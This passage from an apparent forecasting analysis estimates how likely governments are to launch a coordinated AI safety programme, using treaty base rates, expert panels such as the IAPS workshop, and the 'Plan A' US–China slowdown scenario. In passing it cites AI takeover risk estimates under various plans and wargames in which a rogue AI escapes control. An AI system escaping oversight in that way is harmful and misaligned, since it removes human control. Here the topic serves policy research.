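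A one-in-three chance is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate for the US–China Commission's "Manhattan Project-like program". The project that grades the cyber recommendations grew out of the commission that wrote them, and it can count a recommendation as implemented once an executive order exists, whatever the order achieves. Many of the 82 recommendations were also modest. Among the larger ones, Congress created a national cyber director, but it has not moved its oversight of cybersecurity into single committees or revived the Office of Technology Assessment. A programme costing billions of dollars a year would be a bigger request than any of these.

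### What happened to earlier safety programmes

The closest precedents are proposals to reduce a large danger through government action or a treaty. No complete list of them seems to exist. The table includes some well-known failures, because a list of only famous programmes would have the same flaw as the lists of inventions.

| Proposal | Early prominent call | What followed | Years until in operation |
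|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy (the Baruch Plan) | 1946 | The Soviet Union opposed it | Never |
| An end to nuclear tests | 1954 | A partial ban took effect in 1963 | 9 |
| Limits on chemicals that destroy ozone | 1974 | The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 | 15 |
| American help to secure Soviet nuclear weapons | 1991 | Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar programme that year | Under 1 |
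| A search for dangerous asteroids | 1992 | NASA adopted a search target in 1998 | 6 |
| Inspections under the biological weapons treaty | 1995 | The United States rejected the draft in 2001 | Never |
| A ban on all nuclear tests | 1996 (treaty opened) | The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it never took effect | Never |

Four of the seven projects produced a working programme, but 57% is not a usable base rate because choosing different failures would change it. The individual histories are more informative.

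Asteroid detection shows how a government can accept a goal without funding it adequately. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed six new telescopes for about $50 million, plus $10 million a year to run them. NASA never built that network and relied largely on existing telescopes. In 1998 it set a target of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, which it reached a few years late. In 2005 a section of a larger NASA bill passed by Congress extended the target to objects as small as 140 metres wide, with a deadline of 2020. NASA missed that deadline by a wide margin. A forecasting question about whether Congress would order an asteroid survey would have resolved as "yes" many years before the survey was close to complete.

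Nunn–Lugar moved much faster. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed using the US defence budget to help dismantle and guard Soviet weapons. A broader aid plan had just failed in Congress. Their version passed the Senate by 86 votes to 8 and became law in December as part of a bill about a different arms treaty. It allowed up to $400 million in the first year, or about $1 billion in today's money. An AI programme of that size would reach only half of the $2 billion threshold in the draft question on a coordinated safety programme, even though Nunn–Lugar is probably the best-known success of its type.

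The Montreal Protocol's original terms would only have halved the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century, and governments tightened them later, as substitutes became available. The 1963 test ban permitted underground explosions, so both superpowers went on improving their weapons, and each could detect violations without sending inspectors to the other's territory. The three failed proposals would have required more of governments. The Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, the full test ban would have stopped underground explosions as well, and the biological weapons draft would have opened laboratories to foreign visits. Governments do sometimes accept intrusive inspection, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but they seem to have agreed more readily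 to safety measures that didn't interfere with their strategic technologies.

A large fund for safety research would be such a measure, whereas Plan A would slow down a technology that both governments regard as strategic. A forecaster should therefore start with a lower probability for an agreement like Plan A than for a research fund. The five-year limit in the draft question is another reason for caution, because only Nunn–Lugar, of the seven proposals, went from a prominent call to a working programme in that time. Hammond's AI proposal already dates from 2023, but a programme that moved at the pace of the 1963 test ban would still take effect in 2032, a few months too late to count.

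## Structured panels of experts and forecasters

Forecasters who use base rates still have to judge how closely AI resembles the atomic bomb or the computer. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining such judgements as numbers. In 2025, IAPS used this method to ask eleven people whether the US government would lead the development of AIR-10. In 2024, a European panel rated how probable and how desirable it was that the world would build strong institutions for governing AI. Neither panel forecast a coordinated safety programme as such, since the first considered a government-led project and the second considered something closer to a treaty.

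### Revising without having to agree

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s for questions on which experts had opinions but no good data. Participants answer a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and ask the same questions again. After the last round, they take a statistic, usually the median, as the group's answer. Dalkey (1969) argues in *The Delphi Method* that anonymity stops the most talkative member from dominating, controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk, and a statistical answer reduces the pressure to conform because one person's dissent can't hold up the result. Khodyakov (2023) describes the goal as exploring whether a consensus exists, which is different from producing one.

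Dalkey's team tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked for facts that the students would not know but could estimate, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. When a group's median changed in the second round, it moved closer to the truth 64% of the time. In a separate comparison, a group that used questionnaires beat a group that talked face to face on thirteen of twenty questions and lost on the other seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

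Agreement grew much faster than accuracy. How far students moved their answers depended mostly on their distance from the group's median and only weakly on their distance from the truth. Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence". The medians improved partly because the students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate, and the others moved towards them. A rule requiring everyone to agree would have put pressure on these more accurate students to change their answers.

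Sharing written reasons did not obviously help either. In one experiment, which had no control group, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after students had read one another's arguments. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974), a critic within RAND itself, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted more rigorous questionnaires and experiments to replace it.

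The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer variant that keeps the private answers but adds a discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set out the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts study the question and write down a private estimate, then see everyone's estimates under code names. A facilitator leads a discussion, the experts make a second private estimate, and an analyst averages the results. The discussion is meant to expose different readings of the question and share evidence. If half a panel thinks that a "government project" includes a contract with a private company and the other half does not, discussion should remove that disagreement. But if they disagree about whether Congress would fund the project, the average should include both views, because a compromise would hide how uncertain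 the group is.

The protocol has done reasonably well where researchers could check the answers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked eight groups to predict fourteen measurements on or near the Great Barrier Reef, including starfish numbers and water temperature. In the first round, before any discussion, averaging the answers within each group made the typical group's error about a quarter smaller than the typical individual's. Revision after discussion reduced the error by roughly another eighth, with six groups becoming slightly more accurate and two slightly less so. Neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own expertise predicted who would do well.

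### How IAPS ran its workshop

To choose a panel for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney began with 82 possible participants, whom they found through relevant publications, think tanks, former officials and their own contacts. They scored each person on knowledge of the US government, knowledge of AI development and forecasting record, and invited 26. Of the eleven who took part, six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and two large AI companies.

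Eleven participants is a sensible number, since Hemming and colleagues report that groups gain little from growing beyond six to twelve members. The fifteen invitees who did not take part are more of a concern. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for doctors who test treatments for rare diseases, warns that volunteers may hold stronger opinions than other experts. If people who expected a government project were keener to spend three hours discussing one, the workshop's average estimate would be too high. Six of the eleven also remain anonymous, so outsiders can't look up their records.

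The workshop took place online, with a facilitator from RAND. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster, opened it with training aimed mainly at the policy experts who were new to forecasting. They practised on existing Metaculus questions, such as whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2026. For each question, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the Metaculus forecast. Beginners whose ranges contain the forecast only half the time learn from this exercise to give wider ones.

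The organisers then reviewed the definitions, and participants entered their first forecasts and reasons without seeing anyone else's. Next, everyone's forecasts and reasons appeared under pseudonyms. Participants saw the reference-class data only after that, which fits the protocol's advice to hold back background figures until people have thought for themselves. They could change their forecasts at each stage. After discussing their disagreements aloud, they entered their final forecasts.

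For every question, participants gave a best estimate and a 90% interval. An interval around a probability is hard to interpret, because the government will either lead the project or not, and no true percentage will ever be observed. IAPS therefore asked participants to imagine an ideal forecaster, perfectly rational and with all the information anyone could gather, and to give the range in which they were 90% sure this forecaster's answer would fall. That answer need not be 0% or 100%, because even the ideal forecaster doesn't know the future.

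A foundation that has to choose between two grants today can justify the same choice whether the 34% estimate has an interval of 11% to 61% or 30% to 38%. The wide interval matters if the foundation can wait, because more research could change the estimate a lot.

### A one-in-three chance of a government-led project

The workshop's 34% for a government-led project is the average of the participants' best estimates. The interval of 11% to 61% runs from the average of their lower bounds to the average of their upper bounds. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Each group had only five or six people, so one unusual estimate could account for several points of that difference.

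Averaging the bounds is simple, but Hemming and colleagues cite research on 73 earlier elicitations that found it did worse than combining full probability distributions. IAPS tried three more elaborate methods, and none gave a dramatically different answer.

Participants most often gave two reasons to doubt that the government would lead a project. Four expected it to prefer a supporting role, because of pro-market principles or a lack of in-house expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had acted. Three said that officials were more likely to acquire the system once it existed and they had grasped its importance. One doubted that the government would find AIR-10 striking enough to notice, and one doubted that it would spend enough to compete with the companies.

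On the other side, three participants cited national security, especially if China seemed to be catching up or pulling ahead. One pointed to the government's long involvement in risky technology, though a participant noted that there had been fewer such projects since the Cold War. The timing argument has probably grown stronger since the workshop, because private laboratories have kept advancing while federal policy has remained mostly voluntary.

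Participants also split the 34% among five forms that the project could take. The numbers in brackets show how many people gave each reason.

| Form of project | Chance | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | Avoids picking a winner and draws on several companies' talent (4); broad definition (2); common in the past (2); may need no public money (1); OpenAI has a clause on merging with and assisting another project (1) | Administration may not want a large collaboration (2); company rivalries (2); hard to set up quickly (1) |
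| One private contractor | 9% | Companies may want the funding, legal protection and influence (2); government may favour private work, and one company is simpler than several (1) | Government won't want to pick a winner (2); Congress is slow to fund (1); weaker cybersecurity (1) |
| One government laboratory | 4% | Government could ban private AGI research and hire the staff (1); it could nationalise a company before the final project begins (1) | Too little computing power and talent (4); little precedent in information technology (1); tight budgets (1) |
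| Nationalisation midway | 4% | A sudden disaster could force quick action (1) | Public and lobbyists would object (3); more likely after training, once results are visible (2); could stifle innovation (1); staff might resign (1); no precedent in the data (1) |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival might gain very advanced AI (5); government used similar powers during the COVID-19 pandemic (1) | Public and lobbyists would object (3); companies already want to build AIR-10 (2); staff might leave (1) |

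The counts are a poor guide to how much each reason mattered. Five people named a rival's breakthrough as a reason for legal compulsion, the most for any reason in the table, yet legal compulsion got the lowest probability. They were describing what might happen if a rival pulled ahead, and presumably thought that was unlikely or that other responses would come first.

Of the five, the consortium is the most like a coordinated safety programme, because it would put several laboratories under one authority. But a consortium needs only two laboratories, and its purpose could be to beat China. The chance of a safety programme could also be higher than 14%, because a law that let inspectors halt training at every leading company would not count as a government-led project.

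Participants did not mention safety among their reasons for expecting the government to take charge. They mentioned it only among the reasons for a private contractor, since safety-minded companies might want government work to gain more say over the speed of development and the precautions. If the participants were right about why a project would start, the people running it would have been told to put winning ahead of safety.

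Participants estimated a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if there were one. The policy experts estimated 53% and the forecasters 40%. Four participants argued that national security would be the main reason to start the project, so a security agency would probably house it. Three cited the Defense Department's large budget and bipartisan support, and one cited its experience with advanced research.

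Each of the five arguments for civilian control came from a single participant: a military project would look bad; it might exclude the foreign researchers that leading laboratories depend on; the Energy Department has more high-performance computers; a hurried project might bypass the normal chain of command; and the first AIR-10 would probably not be a military system.

### Why the discussion changed so little

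Participants' first forecasts on the main question predicted 90% of the variation between participants in their final forecasts (R² = 0.9).

R² does not measure how far people moved. If three participants went from 10%, 30% and 50% to 20%, 40% and 60%, R² would be 1, although everyone had shifted by ten percentage points. It would also be 1 if they ended at 20%, 30% and 40%, having halved their disagreement. Anderson-Samways and Delaney offer better evidence, having found that the changes were fairly small on average and that there was little convergence. However, eight of the eleven participants said that the reference-class data had led them to raise their forecasts.

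The average width of the 90% intervals rose slightly, from 48.9 percentage points to 50.1. The two people with the lowest final forecasts widened theirs from 2–16% to 0–35% and from 0–25% to 1–40%. They seem to have become less sure after learning that informed people disagreed with them. Some other participants grew more confident, which roughly offset this widening.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the question is very hard. They argue that if forecasters and policy experts can't settle it, an outsider's hunch is even more likely to be wrong, and that people who plan AI policy should prepare for both government-led and private development. They give better protection of model weights as an example of work that helps in either case.

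A sceptic would say the discussion added little information. The participants had probably heard most of the arguments before, nobody had decisive evidence, and a twenty-minute survey of the same eleven people might have produced nearly the same number. On this view, calling the process "structured elicitation" makes the 34% estimate look better supported than it is.

Discussion did little to narrow the workshop participants' estimates, but the average can still be useful. In the reef study by Hemming and colleagues, intervals also stayed the same width on average even as accuracy improved a little, so a lack of narrowing doesn't mean the method failed. Averaging helps even when nobody changes their mind, as long as people make different mistakes. It doesn't correct mistakes they share, and people who follow the same debates about AI may share quite a few. Several participants had at first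 missed that the question about military control assumed a government-led project. The workshop corrected this misunderstanding, whereas a survey would have left their wrong answers in the average.

### Asking separately what people want

People who hope for government action and people who fear it may both overestimate how likely it is. A panel can reduce this problem by asking about hopes and expectations separately. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) did so using a *Policy Delphi*, a version of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreements over policy. Of the 203 experts invited in spring 2024, 22 answered the first round: eight academics, seven people from think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, five from the European Commission or Parliament, and two from industry. Nineteen people answered the second round, seven of them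 new, bringing the total to 29.

Participants rated each statement twice, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) and from 1 (very undesirable) to 5 (very desirable).

| Statement | Average probability rating | Average desirability rating |
|---|---|---|
| In the next ten years, AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Within five years, the European AI Office becomes a powerful agency able to enforce EU law | 3.23 | 3.91 |
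| By the end of the decade, treaties or international bodies provide robust global AI governance | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| In the next few years, safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models | 2.68 | 3.33 |

The experts' predictions sometimes differed from what they wanted. 86% of the panel called the global governance outcome desirable or very desirable, but only 28% called it likely or very likely. The panel was also fairly sure that governments would fail to keep up, an outcome it disliked.

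The ratings on safety restrictions are closer together, but only because fewer people wanted them. About half of the panel called severe restrictions desirable, and about a quarter called them undesirable. One participant thought a focus on safety was insufficient by itself and that policy should also deal with concentrations of power. Another doubted that strict limits were likely, because even the European Union, which they considered unusually open to regulation, had settled for very basic safeguards on the largest open-source models. Ojanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the continued lack of concrete restrictions had borne out the panel's expectation.

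These averages cannot be converted into percentages. A rating of 2.91 is just below "neutral", and "neutral" might mean a 45% chance to one person and "no idea" to another. Subtracting 2.91 from 4.38 does not measure realism either, because the step from "unlikely" to "neutral" may not be the same size as the step from "neutral" to "desirable". "Robust" is also vague, so a participant who had a UN scientific panel in mind would give a higher rating than one who imagined inspectors with the power to shut down a data centre.

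In the second round, participants answered questions about policy options instead of revisiting these statements, so the study cannot show whether feedback would have changed anyone's mind. One option was a new scientific body such as a "CERN for AI", modelled on Europe's shared physics laboratory, which could become a coordinated safety programme if governments gave it that purpose. One participant wanted it to have €100 billion over ten years. The panel rated the importance of such a body at 3.42 out of 5 and disagreed about it more than about any other forum for global cooperation. Participants did not have to estimate how likely it was.

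The gap between the two sets of ratings does not rule out wishful thinking. A panel that rates global governance at 2.91 could still be too hopeful if the realistic rating is 1.5. A better test would check whether the panellists who most wanted an outcome also rated it as more likely. A link would not prove bias, since people may support a policy because they think it can work, but finding no link would be reassuring.

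IAPS did not ask its participants which outcome they wanted, so the policy experts' 40% may reflect what they know about Washington, or a greater liking for government projects than the forecasters had. A panel on the draft question about a coordinated safety programme could separate the two explanations with little extra work by asking each member, privately and before any discussion, for a percentage and then for a rating of how welcome the programme would be.

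## Multiplying conditions and allowing for time

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a whole event directly, as the IAPS workshop did, or they can split the event into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. For a safety agreement between the United States and China, the steps might be that an American president wants one, China accepts it, inspectors can check whether both sides comply, and the companies obey. The result is correct only if each estimate after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Forecasters can easily forget this, and their answer can then be several times too low.

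Much recent argument of this kind concerns Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a verified US–China slowdown. *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for".

### What Plan A asks of governments

Under Plan A, the two countries declare their large holdings of AI chips in 2029, send inspectors to each other's data centres and pause new training runs. Most other countries join them within the year. Development restarts in 2030 under four principles: governments slow it down whenever safety requires, companies publish nearly all their research, firms in many countries catch up with the leaders, and the data centres built under the deal can be switched off or destroyed if it collapses. Development pauses again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead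 of soon after 2030.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says China might accept the deal because its leaders share the Americans' worries about losing control. China is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The authors think inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips, so neither side would have to trust the other. They required foreign governments to behave believably but assumed that the United States would be wise, so the scenario can't be evidence that the United States would want the deal.

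In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has to choose between Plan A and several alternatives. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the scenario's six authors, had already published a similar list in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which sorts possible futures by how much political will they need and how much time for safety work it would provide. The table compares the two lists. The odds are the lowest and highest estimates from five of the six authors, taken from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026).

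| Plan | What it means in AI 2040 | Authors' odds | Greenblatt's 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown with open research | 3–15% | Strong international cooperation buys 10 years |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety | 8–15% | The US government secures 1–3 years |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows development by at least two months | 8–25% | None |
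| C | The leading company gives up at least a month of its lead, without regulation | 10–20% | The leading company uses a lead of 2–9 months |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of resources on safety | 25–50% | A small team inside a company gets limited computing power |
| S | Governments halt frontier development for at least a few years | Part of "other" | None |

Greenblatt also estimated the risk of AI takeover under each plan. It rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort. Each estimate assumes that the plan happens, so it doesn't measure how likely the plan is. Greenblatt recommended working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

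### Where the authors' odds come from

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. It reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, which is higher than the range in the table. The broader wording may explain the difference. A deal that slows development but lets companies keep their methods secret would be something like Plan A but would not meet the definition behind the 3–15%, which includes total research transparency. Kokotajlo thinks transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan.

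The 3–15% range reflects differences between the authors, with the highest estimate five times the lowest. They also differ over Plan D, which all five consider the most likely outcome. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30% each, Greenblatt 28% and Eli Lifland 25%. These figures come from a supplement by Lifland, and Hamamoto quotes his warning that they are "rough best guesses". This suggests that each author estimated the likelihood of each outcome as a whole, without multiplying the probabilities of separate steps.

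In the interview, Kokotajlo said that a major deal with China, a significant slowdown of the companies and total research transparency all seemed unlikely. If each had an independent 30% chance, the chance of all three would be 2.7%, below both ranges. But the steps aren't independent, because a deal with China to slow down would itself slow the companies. If the deal has a 30% chance, and a deal would make a slowdown 90% likely and open research 40% likely, the chance of all three is about 11%.

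The AI Futures Project has also run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research. Kokotajlo remembers about four that ended with most data centres shut down under an international agreement to rebuild slowly and openly. That is roughly 4%, but it excludes some other agreements, because Kokotajlo was describing games that also ended with a rogue AI on the run and a secret government project. In many others, leaders cooperated on a shutdown too late. The players were also guessing what presidents would do, which is what a forecaster is unsure about. About ten further games began with both governments wanting a deal, so they can't help estimate how likely that is.

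Listing rival outcomes has one advantage over multiplying a chain of conditions, because the probabilities of the outcomes must add up to 100%. A critic who multiplies Plan A down to 0.1% has to assign the other 99.9% to other outcomes. If the critic described Plan B or a domestic law in equal detail, the same multiplication would make either one look nearly impossible too.

Plan A is only one kind of coordinated safety programme. A domestic law under Plan C+ could also qualify if it allowed officials to stop training at three leading laboratories. Each author's combined odds for Plans A and C+ fall between 11% and 40%. Some laws under C+ would be too weak to count, which lowers the total, while a halt under Plan S would raise it. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had started with American regulation, followed by an offer to China, and considers that order both more plausible and a better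 strategy. The offer would be more credible if the United States were already restraining its own companies.

### Which conditions belong in the chain

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought that "too many low probability things have to go right" in Plan A, but then decided that the problem was hard and this was the best plan available. That may be true, but it doesn't make the plan any more likely. thezvi includes this reaction in a survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and replies that every future contains unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less likely.

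That is true of complete stories. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland similarly said of the team's earlier scenario that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones are useful even when a particular one is improbable. A forecaster, however, only needs the conditions that the event requires. In the newer scenario, China builds data centres in Canada, where the United States could easily seize them. One critic could not imagine Canadian voters agreeing. They might not, but remote kill switches could serve much the same purpose, so the forecaster doesn't need to count the voters' agreement among the conditions. Greenblatt, who thinks Plan A "isn't likely to happen", argues that a partial version would still be useful.

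It is not always obvious which details are essential. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario before publication, calls it an "optimistic forecast" in his essay *Selective Optimism*. He complains that readers can't distinguish what the authors want from what they included for realism. Kokotajlo concedes that they could have been clearer. The main recommendations are meant to be choices, and nearly everything else is meant to be a prediction of what would follow from them. A forecaster estimating whether governments will adopt Plan A can therefore ignore the economic growth and mass unemployment that the scenario predicts for the 2030s, except where the prospect of them would affect the decision.

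One reader of the announcement pointed out two unstated political conditions. By 2028, American leaders must see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can't separate from relations with China. They must also leave the AI companies in private hands, although a candidate who promised to take them over might well be more popular. Plan A needs the first condition and, as written, the second, but a coordinated safety programme needs neither, since Congress could regulate AI for purely domestic reasons.

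Ngo also objects to treating the future as a race with China and expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries. If that is right, each government would have its own reasons to go slowly, and a slowdown would depend less on diplomacy. thezvi dislikes the race framing too but replies that people in Washington think in those terms, so a scenario that ignored their distrust of China would look unrealistic. Another critic thinks the scenario still understates American hostility. These replies are about opinion today. Kokotajlo says the team has consulted many people and that nobody, including Washington insiders who judge the present well, really knows what will be feasible after AI has changed more of the world.

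Tom Davidson's criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is about what happens if the plan fails. Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study it. The deal would hold back software while the world went on adding computing power, so AI might improve perhaps ten times faster if control were lost. This affects the odds of adoption only indirectly, by giving governments a reason not to sign. Plan A's proposed remedy is to destroy the extra computers if the deal collapses, but both governments would have to accept that too, which adds a condition.

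Agreements can work for a while even if they break down later, according to a reply to one reader's comment on a Forethought page. The reader had dismissed all such arrangements as ignoring a long history of failed international coordination. Astral Codex Ten contrasts the START and New START nuclear treaties, which lasted for decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, with the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of surviving the ten years or so that Plan A needs.

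*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends looking for the routes to safety that depend on the fewest conditions, and interprets Barnett and Scher's case for an Off Switch as an argument of this kind. Counting conditions is a reasonable first check, but how hard they are to meet matters more. If each of four steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 41%, which is higher than that of a single step with a 20% chance.

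### When the steps rise and fall together

As an illustration, suppose a programme needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance of general alarm about AI, shared by voters, officials and foreign governments. If there is alarm, each step has an 85% chance. If there isn't, each has 35%. Considered alone, each step still has a 50% chance, because 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.50. But the chance of all five is now

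0.3 × 0.85⁵ + 0.7 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.137,

or about 14%, more than four times the first answer.

| Step | Chance considered alone | Chance if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far | Same, if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 71% | 21% | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 78% | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | 82% | 14% | 3% |

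The conditional chances rise because each success is evidence of general alarm. After four successes, the probability that the world is in the alarmed state rises from 30% to 94%. A forecaster who imagines each step in today's political climate will write 50% five times instead of the correct values in the third column.

Critics say that long chains of conditions make almost anything look impossible, and the example supports them. With ten such steps, treating them as independent gives 0.1%, while the correct answer is 6%. The error grows with each added step, so a forecaster who assumes independence could make Plan A look hopeless just by describing it in more detail.

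Defenders of the method can reply that the problem is the multiplication, and that the chain still shows how much has to happen. Even if general alarm were certain, five steps at 85% each would give only a 44% chance that all of them happen. The 14% estimate also depends almost entirely on the chance of alarm. If that were 10% instead of 30%, and nothing else changed, the answer would be 5%. The chance of a shock that alarms everyone at once is hard to estimate, so the forecaster has put most of the uncertainty into one number without removing it.

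Steps can also work against each other. Suppose half of all plausible American presidents are hostile to China and half are conciliatory. A hostile president has an 80% chance of getting a deal through Congress, because nobody could accuse them of weakness, but only a 20% chance of getting China to accept. For a conciliatory president, the two figures are reversed. Each step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives 25%, but the true probability is 16% whoever is president. A forecaster who had learned only that multiplying steps gives estimates that are too low would adjust the 25% upwards and make the error worse.

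### Whether the programme starts in time

A programme that begins after AI systems are beyond human control is not much use, so a forecaster may want the chance that it comes before some critical capability. A simple model treats the two as competing events. Suppose programmes start at a rate of g a year and the capability arrives at a rate of a a year. Both rates stay constant, and the events don't influence each other. In any short period the chances of the two events are in the ratio g to a, so the probability that the programme comes first is

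g / (g + a).

If a programme needs d years to set up, the capability must also stay away for that long, which has probability exp(−ad). The chance that a programme is working in time is therefore

g / (g + a) × exp(−ad).

With g = 0.10, a = 0.35 and d = 2, the first formula gives 22% and the second 11%. The rate of 0.10, an assumption chosen for illustration, means that a programme has slightly less than a 10% chance of starting within a year. A rate of 0.35 means that the capability has an even chance of arriving within two years, which is why a two-year set-up period halves the probability.

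That value of a is close to Kokotajlo's view. In July 2026, he gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, and he repeated the estimate to a US Senate subcommittee in September. Other forecasters close to the project have expected slower progress. The table converts each view into a rate by counting from December 2026 to the end of the year named, and keeps g at 0.10.

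| View | Even odds by | a | Programme starts first | Programme is working first (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo in 2026, full automation of AI research | 2028 | 0.35 | 22% | 11% |
| Larsen when work on Plan A began, same event | 2030 | 0.17 | 37% | 26% |
| Latest median among the AI 2027 authors in April 2025, for AGI | 2035 | 0.077 | 56% | 48% |

The last row is old and concerns a slightly different event. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier after finding that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. The Metaculus forecast that AGI will arrive around the end of 2030 would give the same result as the middle row.

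Some people expect nothing of the kind for decades. The journalist Timothy Lee found Plan A so implausible that it was hard to know where to start, partly because Lee doubts that superintelligence would bring near-unlimited power. For a sceptic who sets a at 0.02, the model gives an 80% chance that a programme is working first. That figure is weak grounds for optimism, because governments have less reason to start a programme if AI advances slowly, so g should be lower as well. Rapid advances may raise g by alarming the public.

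Greater political will has a limited effect if it comes late. Tripling g to 0.30 while a stays at 0.35 raises the chance from 11% to 23%. Even a programme that started tomorrow would have only a 50% chance of being ready before the capability arrives, because preparation takes two years.

Shortening the preparation is therefore valuable. With a at 0.35 and g at 0.10, cutting the set-up time from two years to six months would raise the chance from 11% to 19%. Kokotajlo thinks a crash effort could have transparent, monitored data centres running within six to eighteen months, while Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. Kokotajlo adds that inspectors could start without any new technology by visiting data centres and checking that the chips are cold and switched off. That would stop all the work the chips were doing for customers, so it seems likely only in an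 emergency.

The international deal in the scenario comes late by Kokotajlo's own estimate. It begins in 2029, a year before AI research would have become fully automated in the scenario, but after the date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds of that happening. Kokotajlo cites the uncertainty about timing as another reason to regulate at home without waiting for China.

The meaning of "in time" depends on the danger. The Plan D scenario allows about a year between AI that automates coding and superintelligence, so using the later event as the deadline would add only a little time. The deadline is later for someone worried about slower economic and social effects. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer delay before those effects spread, so the government's own actions can also lower a.

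The chance that a programme is operating by a calendar deadline differs from the chance that it is operating before the critical AI capability arrives. The draft question on a coordinated safety programme settles as "yes" if one is operating by the end of 2031. If preparation takes two years, a programme must start within the first three years. With g at 0.10, the probability of that is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. If Kokotajlo is right about when the critical capability will arrive, the chance that a programme is operating both by the deadline and before the capability arrives is only about 8%. In the other cases that settle as "yes", the programme would be too late for its main purpose.

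### Feasible if governments want it

Experts on verification often have to assume that governments are determined to make an agreement work, because otherwise there would be nothing to design. Kokotajlo's schedule of six to eighteen months assumes a crash programme, and Kokotajlo's estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion assumes a government that wants it. A study's rating of an inspection method as highly feasible given strong political will is therefore a conditional probability. If the method has a 90% chance of working when strong political will exists, and there is a 10% chance that it will exist, the method has about a 9% chance of being used successfully.

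Readers easily mistake a conditional probability for an unconditional one. Lifland estimates a 42% chance of a "great future" if the United States attempts Plan A from early 2029. Hamamoto at first reported this as the team's estimated chance of success and later corrected it. Multiplying the 42% by the authors' odds of 3–15% for Plan A gives a chance of about 1% to 6% that the plan happens and leads to a great future.

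Political will and technical feasibility aren't independent, however. A president who has seen a working monitoring device is more likely to propose an agreement that relies on it, and China is more likely to accept. Better verification could therefore raise the chance of a deal as well as the chance that the deal works. A forecaster who combines a future estimate of technical feasibility with the current estimate of political will would miss part of that effect.

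## Prediction markets and public forecasting platforms

Estimates of political will go out of date quickly, and a panel of experts can't meet again every time a senator changes position. People can trade in a prediction market at any hour, so its price can change within minutes of news. The markets below concern AI laws, talks between governments and a training pause at one company. None of these events would amount to a coordinated safety programme, and several of the prices come from markets with very little money in them.

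### How a price becomes a probability

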